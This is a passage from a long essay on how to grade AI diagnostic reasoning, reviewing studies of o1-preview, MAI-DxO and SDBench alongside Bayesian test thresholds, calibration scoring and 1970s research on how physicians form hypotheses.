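### Sutton's "bitter lesson"

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that AI researchers repeatedly make the mistake of building their own understanding of a problem into a system. This helps at first and is satisfying, but progress then levels off, and a more general method that uses far more computation eventually overtakes the system. Sutton's examples include chess, where the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search. Researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game objected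 that people don't play that way. Something similar happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, too, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

Sutton attributes this to the falling cost of computation. Search and learning improve with more computation, but hand-coded knowledge does not. He concludes that "building in how we think we think" fails in the long run, and that researchers should build in only methods that let a system discover structure for itself.

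Applied to diagnosis, Sutton's lesson would be to reward the right answer and let training find whatever reasoning produces it. The three-stage reward that Sun and colleagues used would be a typical case of building our ideas about how we think into a machine. The medical programs of the 1970s also fit Sutton's pattern quite well, since language models trained on vast amounts of general text now do far better than they did.

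Applying this argument to diagnosis raises some problems. Sutton expects hand-built structure to help in the short term, so an experiment in which the steps improve today's models would not count against the lesson, and it is hard to say what would, other than waiting to see. The essay is also about how to build systems, and a developer could accept all of it and still inspect the steps to find out why a system fails. Most importantly, a Go program can play millions of games and get the result of each one immediately. Medicine has no such supply of quick, certain results, and partial credit for the steps should help most when those are scarce.

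### The form of a good argument

Grading the reasoning steps usually means grading text, and language models are trained on many textbooks and exemplary answers. A model could learn to write what a careful diagnostician writes without getting better at diagnosis.

In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (*Science*, April 2026), Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues report a result that illustrates the concern, though they don't present it as an argument for outcome grading. They gave 20 teaching cases to o1-preview, an OpenAI model designed to reason at length before it answers. Two physicians scored its write-ups on a validated 10-point scale for how well a doctor documents clinical reasoning. The model got full marks on 78 of 80 write-ups, compared with 28 of 80 for attending physicians (fully trained doctors) and 16 of 72 for residents (doctors in specialist training).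 The researchers also measured the share of must-not-miss diagnoses that each list of possible diagnoses included at the first presentation. The model's median was 92%, not significantly higher than that of attending physicians, residents or the older GPT-4.

Judged only by its write-ups, o1-preview looked far ahead of experienced doctors, but there was no clear difference in must-not-miss scores, the measure closest to patient safety. This is suggestive at most, because the model and the attending physicians had only 18 of these scores each, too few to detect a modest improvement. Doctors are also less likely than a model to write out their full reasoning, so the write-up scale may have measured thoroughness on paper.

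### o1-preview against physicians

In most of the study, the researchers graded outcomes, and their comparisons with hundreds of physicians came largely from earlier studies. The hardest cases came from *NEJM*'s clinicopathological conferences, in which an expert reasons through a difficult real case before learning the answer. Researchers have tested diagnostic programs on such cases since the 1950s. o1-preview listed the correct diagnosis in 78.3% of 143 cases and ranked it first in 52% of them. It beat a physician baseline on the 101 cases that allowed a comparison. It did about as well on cases published after its training data ended as on earlier ones, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the result. It also chose the right test to order next in 87.5% of the 136 cases where it was asked to.

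The remaining sets of written cases were much smaller:

- On five cases about managing a patient, the model's median score was 89%, compared with 34% for physicians using conventional resources.
- On six diagnostic cases that nobody had ever released publicly, it scored 97% and physicians 74%, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.
- On five primary care cases that asked for the probability of a disease before and after a test, it did about as well as GPT-4, and the estimates of 553 practitioners varied much more widely.

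*Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a letter to *Science* posted by allenlimd, objects that the 55-point gap in the management result can't be cleanly attributed to the model being better than physicians. The result calls for caution because the physicians' answers came from an earlier study and there were only five cases.

The emergency department experiment is stronger evidence, because it used real records that nobody had edited for teaching. The researchers took the records of 76 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and cut each one off at three points: triage on arrival, the first assessment by an emergency physician, and admission to a ward or intensive care. At each point, the full o1 model and two attending physicians in internal medicine listed up to five diagnoses. Two other attending physicians graded the lists without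 knowing who had written them, and nearly always said they couldn't tell. The table shows how often a list contained the exact diagnosis or something very close to it.

| Point in the visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead was largest at triage, when the least information was available. By the time patients were admitted, it was too small to distinguish from chance. The graders gave the same score to only 54% of the lists they both marked, so individual percentages are rough. But random disagreement shouldn't favour the model, because the graders didn't know the source of each list.

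Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI, pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the task was to give a second opinion, and that nobody was making decisions in real time or treating patients. Brodeur and colleagues call their study a proof of concept. Emergency doctors often have to decide who needs attention first, who can go home and what to do immediately, and may not need an exact diagnosis for any of these. Adam Rodman, one of the senior researchers, told Narang (2026), in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, that the models work well with information a physician has already gathered, but are not good at examining a patient or phoning around for missing history. For someone who cares about outcomes, these limits are a reason to measure what happens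 to patients as well. Brodeur and colleagues call for prospective trials to do that.

The results are also old by the standards of the field. The first version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), appeared in December 2024, and "superhuman" was gone from the title by the time *Science* published it. OpenAI has since released o3, GPT-5 and, in April 2026, GPT-5.5, so current models probably diagnose better than these figures suggest. Work inside a hospital's records system has proved harder. In *PhysicianBench* (2026), which tests models as agents in electronic health records, GPT-5.5 completed 46.3% of tasks on a single attempt, and the next-best model completed 31.7%. GPT-5.5 succeeded on all three of its attempts at fewer than a third of the tasks.

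### Making the diagnostician ask

Nori and colleagues argue that giving a model the complete record hides the mistakes that matter in practice, including premature closure and ordering every test available. Their benchmark, SDBench, turns 304 *NEJM* conference cases into simulated encounters. A doctor or an AI system starts with two or three sentences about the patient. One case opens with a 52-year-old man in Argentina who has a fever and respiratory failure, with shadows on his lung scan and an unusually high proportion of red cells in his blood. The doctor or AI system can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a single final diagnosis.

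A language model called the Gatekeeper has the whole case file and releases a finding only when the diagnostician asks for it specifically. An order for a complete blood count gets a result, for example, but "blood work" is too vague. The Gatekeeper doesn't interpret results or give hints. In early trials it answered "not available" when the published case didn't mention a test, but people could tell from this that they were on the wrong track. The researchers then had it invent a plausible result consistent with the rest of the case, without revealing that it was invented. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its responses flagged eight as possibly problematic and concluded that none gave the diagnosis away.

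A second model, the Judge, compares the final diagnosis with the published one on a five-point scale. A score of four or more counts as correct, meaning the core disease is right and any omission would hardly change the treatment. Physicians independently graded 112 diagnoses and disagreed with the Judge on five, four of which they thought it had graded too strictly. The researchers score cost separately, counting each round of questions as a $300 visit and pricing tests at the rates a large American health system published in 2023.

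Cost is a rough measure of the burden on the patient, and including it reveals indiscriminate testing. But it leaves out pain, risk and delay. The benchmark also has no healthy patients, so it can't measure how often a system would find a disease in someone who has none.

### The physicians' score

The peer-reviewed version appeared in *Science* in October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of the *NEJM* cases. Physicians got 36% right with textbooks and online references and 22% without. On a new set of more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

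News coverage such as Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reported that the tool was more than twice as accurate as general physicians. The 2025 version had reported that it was four times as accurate. In that version, the researchers barred their 21 physicians from using any outside help, including search engines, because the original cases were online. The later figures suggest that this rule alone accounts for much of the gap.

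The physicians had other handicaps. All were generalists working alone, on cases that *NEJM* had chosen for their difficulty and that a generalist would usually refer to a specialist. They typed their questions to a program and couldn't see or examine anyone. In the 2025 version they completed an average of 36 cases each, spending about 12 minutes on each case. Nori and colleagues acknowledge most of this, and ask whether to compare such systems with individual doctors or with whole hospital teams. If the purpose is to help a lone doctor in a remote clinic, the individual is the right comparison. We can infer little from the 36% about how a teaching hospital would do.

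A planned study at Beth Israel Deaconess would test MAI-DxO with real patients instead of a simulator. Patients will receive their usual care, and those who agree will also talk to MAI-DxO, so researchers can compare its recommendations with the doctors'.

### Hypothesis testing inside MAI-DxO

Microsoft graded MAI-DxO by accuracy and cost, but built it from hypothetico-deductive steps. A single language model plays five roles. Dr. Hypothesis ranks the three most likely diseases and revises their probabilities after each finding. Dr. Test-Chooser chooses up to three tests that best distinguish between them. Dr. Challenger looks for contradictory evidence and proposes tests that could prove the leading diagnosis wrong. Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper tests, and Dr. Checklist checks that the requests are valid and the reasoning is consistent. The panel then decides together whether to ask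 a question, order tests or give a diagnosis.

Nori and colleagues published one complete run, on a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness, swelling and thickened tissue around her heart and kidneys. After several rounds of questions, the panel listed IgG4-related disease (an immune disorder that thickens tissue), Erdheim-Chester disease (a rare build-up of immune cells) and lymphoma. It ordered the blood test that would best support the first. The result was normal, so that disease dropped to third place, and the panel ordered a biopsy and X-rays of the leg bones to separate the other two. Both results were as expected for Erdheim-Chester disease. The run is a very clear example of the method, but perhaps too neat. The Gatekeeper invented the blood result, the biopsy and the X-rays while it had access to the published diagnosis, and real test results are less clear-cut.

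One can find out what the roles contribute by comparing MAI-DxO with the same model working from a short prompt that tells it to ask questions, order tests and reach a diagnosis. Сизов (2026) gives these comparisons in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, a Ukrainian news report on the *Science* data.

| Diagnostician | Complex cases | Emergency cases |
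|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | little different from MAI-DxO |
| GPT-5 in MAI-DxO | 83% | 80% |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 72% | about 85% |
| GPT-5.5 in MAI-DxO | almost 87% | about 85% |
| Physicians | 36% with references, 22% without | 47% |

With GPT-5, the roles added about four points on the complex cases and cut the cost of testing from about $8,400 to about $5,400 per case. Weaker models gained more accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model, went from 46.4% to almost 69%. But the gap between weak and strong models was larger than any gain from the roles, which is roughly what Sutton would predict. GPT-5.5 broke the pattern by gaining about 15 points, but it also did worse than the older GPT-5 when working alone, so the short prompt may have suited it badly.

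As with AegisDx, these comparisons can't show that the hypothesis steps caused the improvement. MAI-DxO adds the list, the challenges, the cost control and the consistency checks together, and it limits how many tests the model can order at once. No variant in the 2025 version removes only Dr. Hypothesis or only Dr. Challenger. The researchers read through cases on which MAI-DxO and the plain model disagreed, and thought the plain model tended to stick with its first impression. In one, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. The plain model fixed on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. Dr. Hypothesis raised the possibility of a toxin from inside the hospital in the first round, the panel asked about hand sanitiser, the patient admitted drinking it, and the case cost $795. An early hypothesis led directly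 to the deciding question here, but this is a single case picked by the system's developers.

Models such as o3 and GPT-5 reason at length before answering, and may well list and exclude diseases without anyone telling them to. In the 2025 version, MAI-DxO significantly improved the accuracy of every model except o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI's two reasoning models in the test, whose costs fell instead. Strong models may not need to list and exclude diseases, or they may already do so. Accuracy scores fit both explanations.

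Other work has also found that the value of such scaffolding varies. *EviDx* (2026) describes a system that challenges a model's diagnosis if the model's probabilities are still spread across several diseases or it has gathered too little evidence. The system improved multiple-choice accuracy over a single agent for GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 on one dataset, but the results on open-ended diagnosis depended more on the model.

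Microsoft expects systems like MAI-DxO to last, and *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* calls orchestrating several language models critical to managing complex clinical work. Someone who grades only outcomes doesn't need to decide whether that is true. The developer should keep MAI-DxO's roles if they raise accuracy or lower cost, and can remove them if a later model does as well without them.

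## The case for grading probabilities and choice of tests

Suppose two models read the 34-year-old woman's record before anyone has asked her about past highs. The first answers "depressive disorder" with 95% probability. The second gives the same answer at 60%, puts bipolar type II disorder at 25%, and recommends asking whether she has ever had a spell of unusual energy. Both diagnoses are wrong, so a grader who looks only at the diagnosis gives neither model any credit. On a third view of the right standard, the second model did much better, because its confidence was closer to what the record justified and it picked a question worth asking. On this view, it doesn't matter whether the model also wrote out a summary and a list of exclusions.

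### Probability and value

This view predates the use of the label "hypothetico-deductive" in medicine. Ledley and Lusted (1959), in *Reasoning foundations of medical diagnosis*, combined symbolic logic, probability and value theory. Logic rules out the diseases that the findings contradict. Probability ranks those that remain, and the ranking changes as new findings come in. Value theory weighs the possible good and bad results of each treatment, since the most probable disease isn't always the one to act on first.

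The Present Illness Program of the 1970s had no principled rule for when to stop asking questions. Two of its developers supplied one in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980), which derives two probabilities of disease at which a doctor's best choice changes. Below the testing threshold, the disease is so unlikely that the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the test-treatment threshold, it is so likely that the doctor should treat without testing further. A test is worth doing only between the two thresholds, where its result could change the doctor's decision.

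### The thyroid test in numbers

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds, the probability that a patient has the disease divided by the probability that she doesn't:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the result is in people with the disease than in people without it. It depends on the test's sensitivity (the share of people with the disease who test positive) and its specificity (the share of people without it who test negative):

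- likelihood ratio of a positive result = sensitivity / (1 − specificity)
- likelihood ratio of a negative result = (1 − sensitivity) / specificity

Suppose that 5% of patients like this woman have hypothyroidism, and that the blood test has a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 95%. Her odds before the test are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.98 / 0.05 = 19.6, which raises the odds to 19.6 to 19, a probability of about 51%. A negative result has a likelihood ratio of 0.02 / 0.95, or about 0.02, which lowers the probability to about 0.1%.

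Of 1,000 women like her, 50 have the disease, and 49 of them test positive. The other 950 don't have it, but about 48 of them test positive too. A positive result therefore means about an even chance of disease, which is lower than many people expect from such a good test.

Information theory puts a number on how much a test is likely to teach the doctor. Uncertainty, or entropy, is measured in bits:

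H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over the possible diagnoses. *Information theory and diagnostic reasoning in primary care* gives the example of four equally likely diagnoses, which have an entropy of 2 bits. If a finding raises one of them to 70% and leaves the others at 10% each, the entropy falls to 1.36 bits, so the finding gained 0.64 bits. Before a test, nobody knows what the result will be, so the expected information gain is the present entropy minus the average entropy afterwards, with each result weighted by its probability:

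expected gain = H(before) − [P(positive) × H(after positive) + P(negative) × H(after negative)]

For the thyroid question, the entropy before the test is 0.286 bits. About 9.65% of such patients test positive, which leaves 1.0 bit of uncertainty, and 90.35% test negative, which leaves 0.012 bits. The average afterwards is 0.108 bits, so the expected gain is about 0.18 bits, more than 60% of the initial uncertainty. A positive result is still important to find out, even though it leaves the doctor more uncertain than before by making an unlikely diagnosis about as likely as not.

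### Why the most informative test may not be the most useful

Suppose a doctor thinks a patient's chest pain is about equally likely to come from muscle strain or acid reflux, with a 1% chance of a torn aorta. A perfect test to tell strain from reflux would provide about 1 bit of information, and a perfect scan for the tear would provide at most 0.08 bits. But strain and reflux can wait until next week, while an untreated tear can kill the patient within hours, so the scan may well be the better choice. *Information theory and diagnostic reasoning in primary care* acknowledges that an informative test can also be unsuitable because it is invasive or expensive.

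The two thresholds bring in these costs and dangers. Let B be the benefit of treating someone who has the disease, C the harm of treating someone who doesn't, and T the cost or risk of the test itself, all in the same units. Comparing the expected results of withholding treatment, testing and treating gives:

- testing threshold = [(1 − specificity) × C + T] / [(1 − specificity) × C + sensitivity × B]
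- test-treatment threshold = [specificity × C − T] / [specificity × C + (1 − sensitivity) × B]

With made-up values of 10 for B, 2 for C and 0.1 for T, the thyroid thresholds are about 2% and 86%. The woman's probability of 5% lies between them, so the doctor should test. A negative result lowers it to 0.1%, below the lower threshold, and the doctor can stop. A positive result raises it to 51%, still between the thresholds, so the doctor should test again, perhaps by measuring the thyroid's own hormone. If the second test were just as accurate and its errors were independent of the first test's, another positive result would raise the probability to about 95%, high enough to treat.

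These formulas also explain must-not-miss diagnoses. When treatment saves lives, B is very large, and the testing threshold can fall well below 1%.

The formulas simplify a thyroid test result to positive or negative, but the laboratory reports a hormone level, and the best cutoff depends on how likely the disease was before the test. In *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, Mungan shows that ignoring this leads doctors to test too little.

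### Grading a model's confidence

Under this standard, a grader first checks whether a model is well calibrated. For example, about 70% of the diagnoses it gives at 70% probability should turn out to be right. Calibration isn't enough, because in a clinic where 5% of tired patients have hypothyroidism, a model could give every one of them a 5% probability and be perfectly calibrated but useless. The probabilities also have to be higher for the patients who have the disease.

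The Brier score rewards both. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the diagnosis is right and 0 if it is wrong, so lower is better. A diagnosis given a 70% probability scores 0.09 if it is right and 0.49 if it is wrong. In the opening example, the model that was 95% sure of depressive disorder scores 0.90 on that diagnosis and the more cautious model scores 0.36. A model gets the best score on average by reporting the probabilities it has grounds for.

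It isn't clear how best to measure the probability a language model gives to a diagnosis. One can ask the model to state it, or look at the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, but the second method can give a likely disease a low probability because its name is an unlikely phrase. *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* is subtitled "next-word probability is not pre-test probability". In *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model–Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports*, Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues used a small model to score how predictable each proposed diagnosis was from the text of 392 case reports. A randomly chosen correct diagnosis was more predictable than a randomly chosen wrong one only about two times in three. The diagnoses came from GPT-4 and other models of its generation, so the result is better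 evidence about the scoring method than about current systems.

Developers can train for better calibration. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, fine-tuned the confidence already present in a model's next-word probabilities to match how often the model answered correctly from the evidence it had so far. This cut the Brier score by up to 60% on clinical diagnosis and general question answering. LA-CDM, a diagnostic system that forms hypotheses and chooses tests, is also trained partly for calibration. Results without such training are mixed. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), a medical model's confidence rose with the strength of the evidence and fell when key information was missing, but newer models weren't reliably better at this.

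### Doctors and models on the same questions

Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, surveyed 553 American practitioners, who estimated the probability of a disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. One question, about a hypothetical test for a rare disease, required only arithmetic. The right answer after a positive result was 2%, but the median answer was 95%. This overestimation doesn't seem limited to the United States. In *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, 414 family doctors in Istanbul overestimated the probability in all six clinical scenarios and also answered 95% to a similar hypothetical question.

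Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, put the same questions to GPT-4 100 times each. It got the arithmetic right. Brodeur and colleagues later repeated the exercise with o1-preview. These are the median estimates after a positive test on the four realistic cases, next to the range that a review of the medical literature supports:

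| Condition | Literature | o1-preview | GPT-4 | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 46–65% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Breast cancer | 3–9% | 2.8% | 7.8% | 50% |
| Reduced blood flow to the heart | 2–11% | 10.9% | 68.7% | 70% |
| Urinary tract infection | 0–8.3% | 90% | 90% | 80% |

Across these cases, including the estimates before testing and after a negative result, o1-preview had a smaller average error than the clinicians on 11 of 12 estimates. Part of a model's advantage comes from consistency. Before the urine test, GPT-4's median estimate was 26% and the clinicians' was 20%, when the right answer was at most 1%, but GPT-4's average error was smaller because the clinicians' answers were so scattered. The question also wrongly described the case as a urinary infection, when the patient had bacteria in the urine but no symptoms. Some clinicians noticed this, but GPT-4 did not.

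Bayes' rule can show where an estimate went wrong. For breast cancer, the clinicians' median estimate rose from 5% before the test to 50% after it, which multiplies the odds by 19. The middle of the literature's ranges implies a factor of about 25, so they read the test roughly correctly but started with a probability about twenty times too high. In the heart case, they started too high and also overestimated the strength of the test, multiplying the odds by about 21 when the evidence justified about 2.5. A model trained on what doctors write might pick up both habits, and the identical 95% for pneumonia suggests it may have. But a handful of short cases and two old models can't settle how well current models estimate probabilities.

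### How far a finding should move a hypothesis

Medical educators had a way to test this before language models existed. In a script concordance test, the examinee reads a short case and a hypothesis, then learns one new finding and rates how it changes the hypothesis's likelihood, usually on a scale from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). The score depends on agreement with a panel of experts, so there need not be one correct answer (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008, *Script Concordance Tests*). Typically the panel's most common answer earns full credit and less common ones earn partial credit.

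McCoy and colleagues (2025) assembled 750 such questions from 10 datasets and compared 10 models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians. According to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, OpenAI's o3 scored highest of the models, at 67.8%. The best models matched or beat students on several of the tests but fell short of senior residents and attending physicians. Models trained to reason at length overused the ends of the scale and often failed to recognise when a new finding should change nothing.

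Agreement with doctors is an imperfect measure, because doctors estimated probabilities badly in the surveys. A well-calibrated model could score lower for not making the same mistakes as the panel. That probably didn't happen here. Doctors tend to overreact to positive results, so a model that raises its estimates even more than they do is unlikely to be more accurate.

*ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) brought the format closer to practice with 194 cases written from real emergency department notes. At each step, the model had to rescore and rerank several competing diagnoses. A revised version included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are about a year old. Seven of the eight models agreed moderately well with the doctors' consensus, with a weighted kappa of 0.65 to 0.69 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). GPT-5.2 scored the same with and without extended reasoning.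 Two physicians who scored the steps independently gave exactly the same score only 52.6% of the time, so a model could not be expected to match the consensus perfectly. But the physicians' final rankings correlated with each other at 0.77, while GPT-5.2's correlated with the consensus at only 0.63.

When Mehandru and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the physicians' reasons for each update, it ranked the right diagnosis first in 85% of cases, up from 70%. This may mean, as they suggest, that models have the knowledge but struggle to update on it. But one of the sample reasons ends by naming the least likely diagnosis, so some of the reasons came close to giving part of the answer. The researchers also note that the reasons may have worked by directing attention to the relevant diagnosis.

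Updating is hard to grade because the grader has to know how much weight the earlier estimate deserved. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, had models use intensive care records to estimate the risk that a patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. They kept the patient's data fixed and changed only the earlier estimate that they attributed to the model. Raising it from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by 26 percentage points on average. If the earlier figure were a real prior and the data were all new, the odds should differ by a factor of 81, and a 26-point rise would usually be too small. But Zeng and Zhang had made the figure up, and the model could already see the last day's readings, so it would have done better to ignore the figure.

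Their other results are easier to interpret. Showing the main model its own real earlier estimate made its next one worse in 46% of cases and better in 30%. Strong evidence that a patient was getting worse raised the estimated risk by 45 points and a matching improvement lowered it by 26, though equal changes in oxygen readings aren't necessarily equally strong evidence. Prompts that warned the model not to rely on its earlier estimate didn't improve its accuracy. But all eight models in the study were fairly small, and the main one predicted ventilation barely better than chance.

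### When to answer and what to order

A good forecaster also has to recognise when there is too little evidence for an answer. Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, tested this with 1,050 published cases, revealing about 26 findings per case one at a time. After each finding, the model could wait or commit to one of ten diagnoses. The researchers counted an answer as premature, even if it was correct, when the model gave it before the evidence had ruled out every alternative.

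All nine models often answered too early or too late, and letting them reason at length made things worse. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from Alibaba, answered early in 37% of cases without extended reasoning and in 94% with it. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 37%, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy rose from 31 to 74 percentage points. Calibration got worse in all seven models tested with and without extended reasoning. The researchers also shuffled the findings that came before the decisive one. By Bayes' rule, the order of the evidence makes no difference, but shuffling changed the outcome in 29% to 53% of cases. The models' probabilities at the decisive point barely changed, so the problem seems to lie more in when they chose to answer than in how they interpreted the evidence.

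The cut-off is somewhat suspect because three AI models placed it and the researchers kept only the cases where all three agreed. It is also stricter than medical practice, where doctors often have to act before ruling out every alternative. But answering too early did reduce accuracy. When the researchers took cases in which a model had answered early and made it wait until the cut-off to answer, accuracy rose by 30 to 48 points.

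The models in that experiment were given the findings without having to ask for them, and other studies have found that models often fail to seek decisive evidence. *Diagnosing Before the Answer*, the emergency chest-pain environment, offers a way to grade the choice of tests. It scores each model on the opening presentation alone, after the model has ordered its own tests, and with all the evidence at once. The share of the gap between the first and third scores that the second score closes shows how useful the model's chosen tests were. Four emergency physicians in China worked through the same cases and spent more on tests than any model, which the researchers attributed to defensive medicine. Matching what doctors order would therefore be a poor standard for this skill.

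### Objections to the probability standard

*Nobody knows the real prior.* The 5% in the thyroid example was an assumption. *Information theory and diagnostic reasoning in primary care* points out that prevalence varies between clinics and patient groups, and that much of the evidence comes from hospitals, whose patients differ from a general practitioner's. But a rough prior is often good enough. If the woman's true prior were anywhere from 3% to 20%, a negative result would leave her at about 0.5% or less and a positive one would put her between 38% and 83%. With the thresholds of 2% and 86%, the doctor would respond to each result in the same way throughout that range. A more precise prior would matter only if the resulting probability were near a threshold. A grader can also check calibration against patients' outcomes without agreeing on any prior beforehand.

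The likelihood ratios can cause worse errors. Fatigue and weight gain often occur together, so multiplying their likelihood ratios as if they were independent counts the same evidence twice. Like the hypothetico-deductive method, the calculation also leaves out any disease that nobody has thought of.

Doctors mostly don't calculate probabilities, but the surveys suggest that this sometimes harms patients, so it is hardly a reason to excuse a computer from doing so. In *MedClarify* (2026), an AI agent asks follow-up questions and applies Bayes' rule explicitly after each reply, because adding the new answer to the case file doesn't guarantee that the model's confidence will change as the evidence warrants. The inputs to the formula are still estimates. Graders can also judge a model's prose without arithmetic. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) gives top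 marks for revising a differential in proportion to the evidence, taking account of how common each disease is and not double-counting related findings. It gives the lowest mark for ignoring an important finding or revising the differential in the wrong direction.

*A probability gives a colleague little to check.* A doctor who reads "bipolar type II, 62%" can't tell which findings produced the number. One patient's outcome can't show that it was wrong either, since a 62% diagnosis should fail 38 times in 100. A hospital can use calibration over thousands of past predictions to decide how far to trust a model, but this doesn't help much at the bedside. A fuller Bayesian account would list the prior, each finding and its likelihood ratio, and a colleague could dispute any line of it, as the breast cancer example suggests. But language models don't normally work from such a list, and asking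 one to write it afterwards raises the same doubts as any other written reasoning. The difficulty of checking a probability seems to be the best reason for wanting the steps as well.

### Common ground with the hypothetico-deductive method

Hypothetico-deductive and probabilistic reasoning both start with several candidate diseases and favour tests whose results would differ between them. Many of the first method's informal ideas have a counterpart in probability. A successful prediction has a likelihood ratio that is above 1 but finite, so it supports a hypothesis without confirming it. Ruling out a disease with evidence means lowering its probability below the testing threshold, and premature closure means stopping while another test would still be worth doing.

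Exclusion by criteria also fits a probabilistic approach, if a little awkwardly. An established hypomanic episode has a likelihood ratio of zero for depressive disorder, which rules out that diagnosis whatever its prior probability. All the uncertainty is then about whether the episode happened.

The two views would lead to different grades for a model that orders the right tests and gives well-calibrated probabilities but never lists candidate diagnoses. Checking calibration also shares a drawback with grading only diagnoses, since it takes hundreds of patients with confirmed diagnoses to show that a model is right about 70% of the time when it gives a probability of 70%.

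## Do good diagnosticians reason this way?

One reason to train a machine on the hypothetico-deductive steps is that researchers who watched good doctors at work in the 1970s found that they used them. But medical students used the same steps and reached worse diagnoses, so most researchers in the field stopped looking for a method of reasoning that makes someone an expert and began to study what experts know.

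### Watching doctors at work

Gordon, in *Heuristic Training for Diagnostic Problem Solving Among Advanced Medical Students*, writes that medical schools had typically assumed a doctor should gather the facts thoroughly and impartially, and interpret them afterwards. In the early 1970s, Arthur Elstein, Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka of Michigan State University studied what physicians actually do. They had experienced clinicians and students question simulated patients, who portray the same illness for every doctor, and encouraged the participants to think aloud. In a talk put online by the University of Oxford (2013), the speaker recalls that all the doctors had three to five hypotheses in mind within seconds or minutes.

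Elstein and his colleagues thought that early hypotheses make the problem manageable. "What is wrong with this patient?" has thousands of possible answers, while "Is it an underactive thyroid?" has two. In another Michigan State dissertation, Allal found that physicians' first ideas about a problem came mainly from direct association in memory, apparently not from a deliberate search. So even in the research that made the method famous, something like pattern recognition produced the hypotheses.

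The second programme, at McMaster University in Canada, began with the neurologist Howard Barrows. Barrows and Tamblyn (1980), in *Problem-Based Learning*, recount that Barrows worked briefly with Shulman and Elstein in 1969 and adapted one of their techniques, in which doctors watch a videotape of the consultation and recall what they were thinking at each point. Barrows first tried it on neurologists, residents and students, and was dismayed that most of the students and residents "did not seem to think at all". Some collected data by rote and tried to add it up at the end. Others based a diagnosis on a single symptom and never considered an alternative.

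That study could not show how an average physician works, so the McMaster group turned to general practice. In *The clinical reasoning of randomly selected physicians in general medical practice*, Barrows, Norman and colleagues (1982) picked 18 family physicians and 19 general internists at random and studied 62 of their consultations with simulated patients, each presenting one of four problems. The physicians consistently formed several hypotheses early and used them to decide what to ask next, rather than working through a standard list of questions before interpreting the answers. Their approach varied little from one problem to another.

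Both programmes relied on doctors' accounts of their own thinking, which may be inaccurate. But the doctors' questions were taped, which would make it hard to invent early hypotheses afterwards, so the basic description is probably sound.

McMaster also made it a model for teaching. In problem-based learning, students start from a patient's problem and look up what they need to understand it. Barrows and Tamblyn used the findings about practising physicians to define the skills students should learn this way.

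### Students use the same steps

If the method were the source of expertise, students should acquire it gradually. Neufeld, Norman and colleagues (1981), in *Clinical problem-solving by medical students*, tested this by comparing students from three classes with a group of doctors. They also followed 22 students from before their hospital training to their first year after graduation, observing them once a year. Each student examined a simulated patient, then used the videotape to recall their thinking. The researchers used the transcripts to produce several measures of the reasoning process and four measures of how well the consultation went.

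Diagnosis and management improved with training, but most measures of the reasoning process were unrelated to training. Neufeld and colleagues concluded that this process stays much the same from entry to medical school until practice. Only one process measure, a score for the content of the student's hypotheses, was associated with both more training and better results.

Norman (2005), in *Research in clinical reasoning*, a review by one of the McMaster researchers, sums up both programmes in similar terms. Experts did not produce more hypotheses than novices or produce them sooner. Their hypotheses were better, and the accuracy of the early ones strongly predicted the final diagnosis. (Barrows and colleagues found that promptness mattered as well, so the point about speed is less certain.)

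In the case of the 34-year-old woman, a student might write a good summary, list depressive disorder, anaemia, adjustment disorder and poor sleep, and test each properly. The student would still diagnose depressive disorder, because bipolar type II disorder was never on the list.

Expert diagnosticians form and test hypotheses, but so do beginners, just as chess champions and novices both consider moves and the likely replies. Norman criticized the method as a theory of expertise because it was too general to distinguish experts from beginners.

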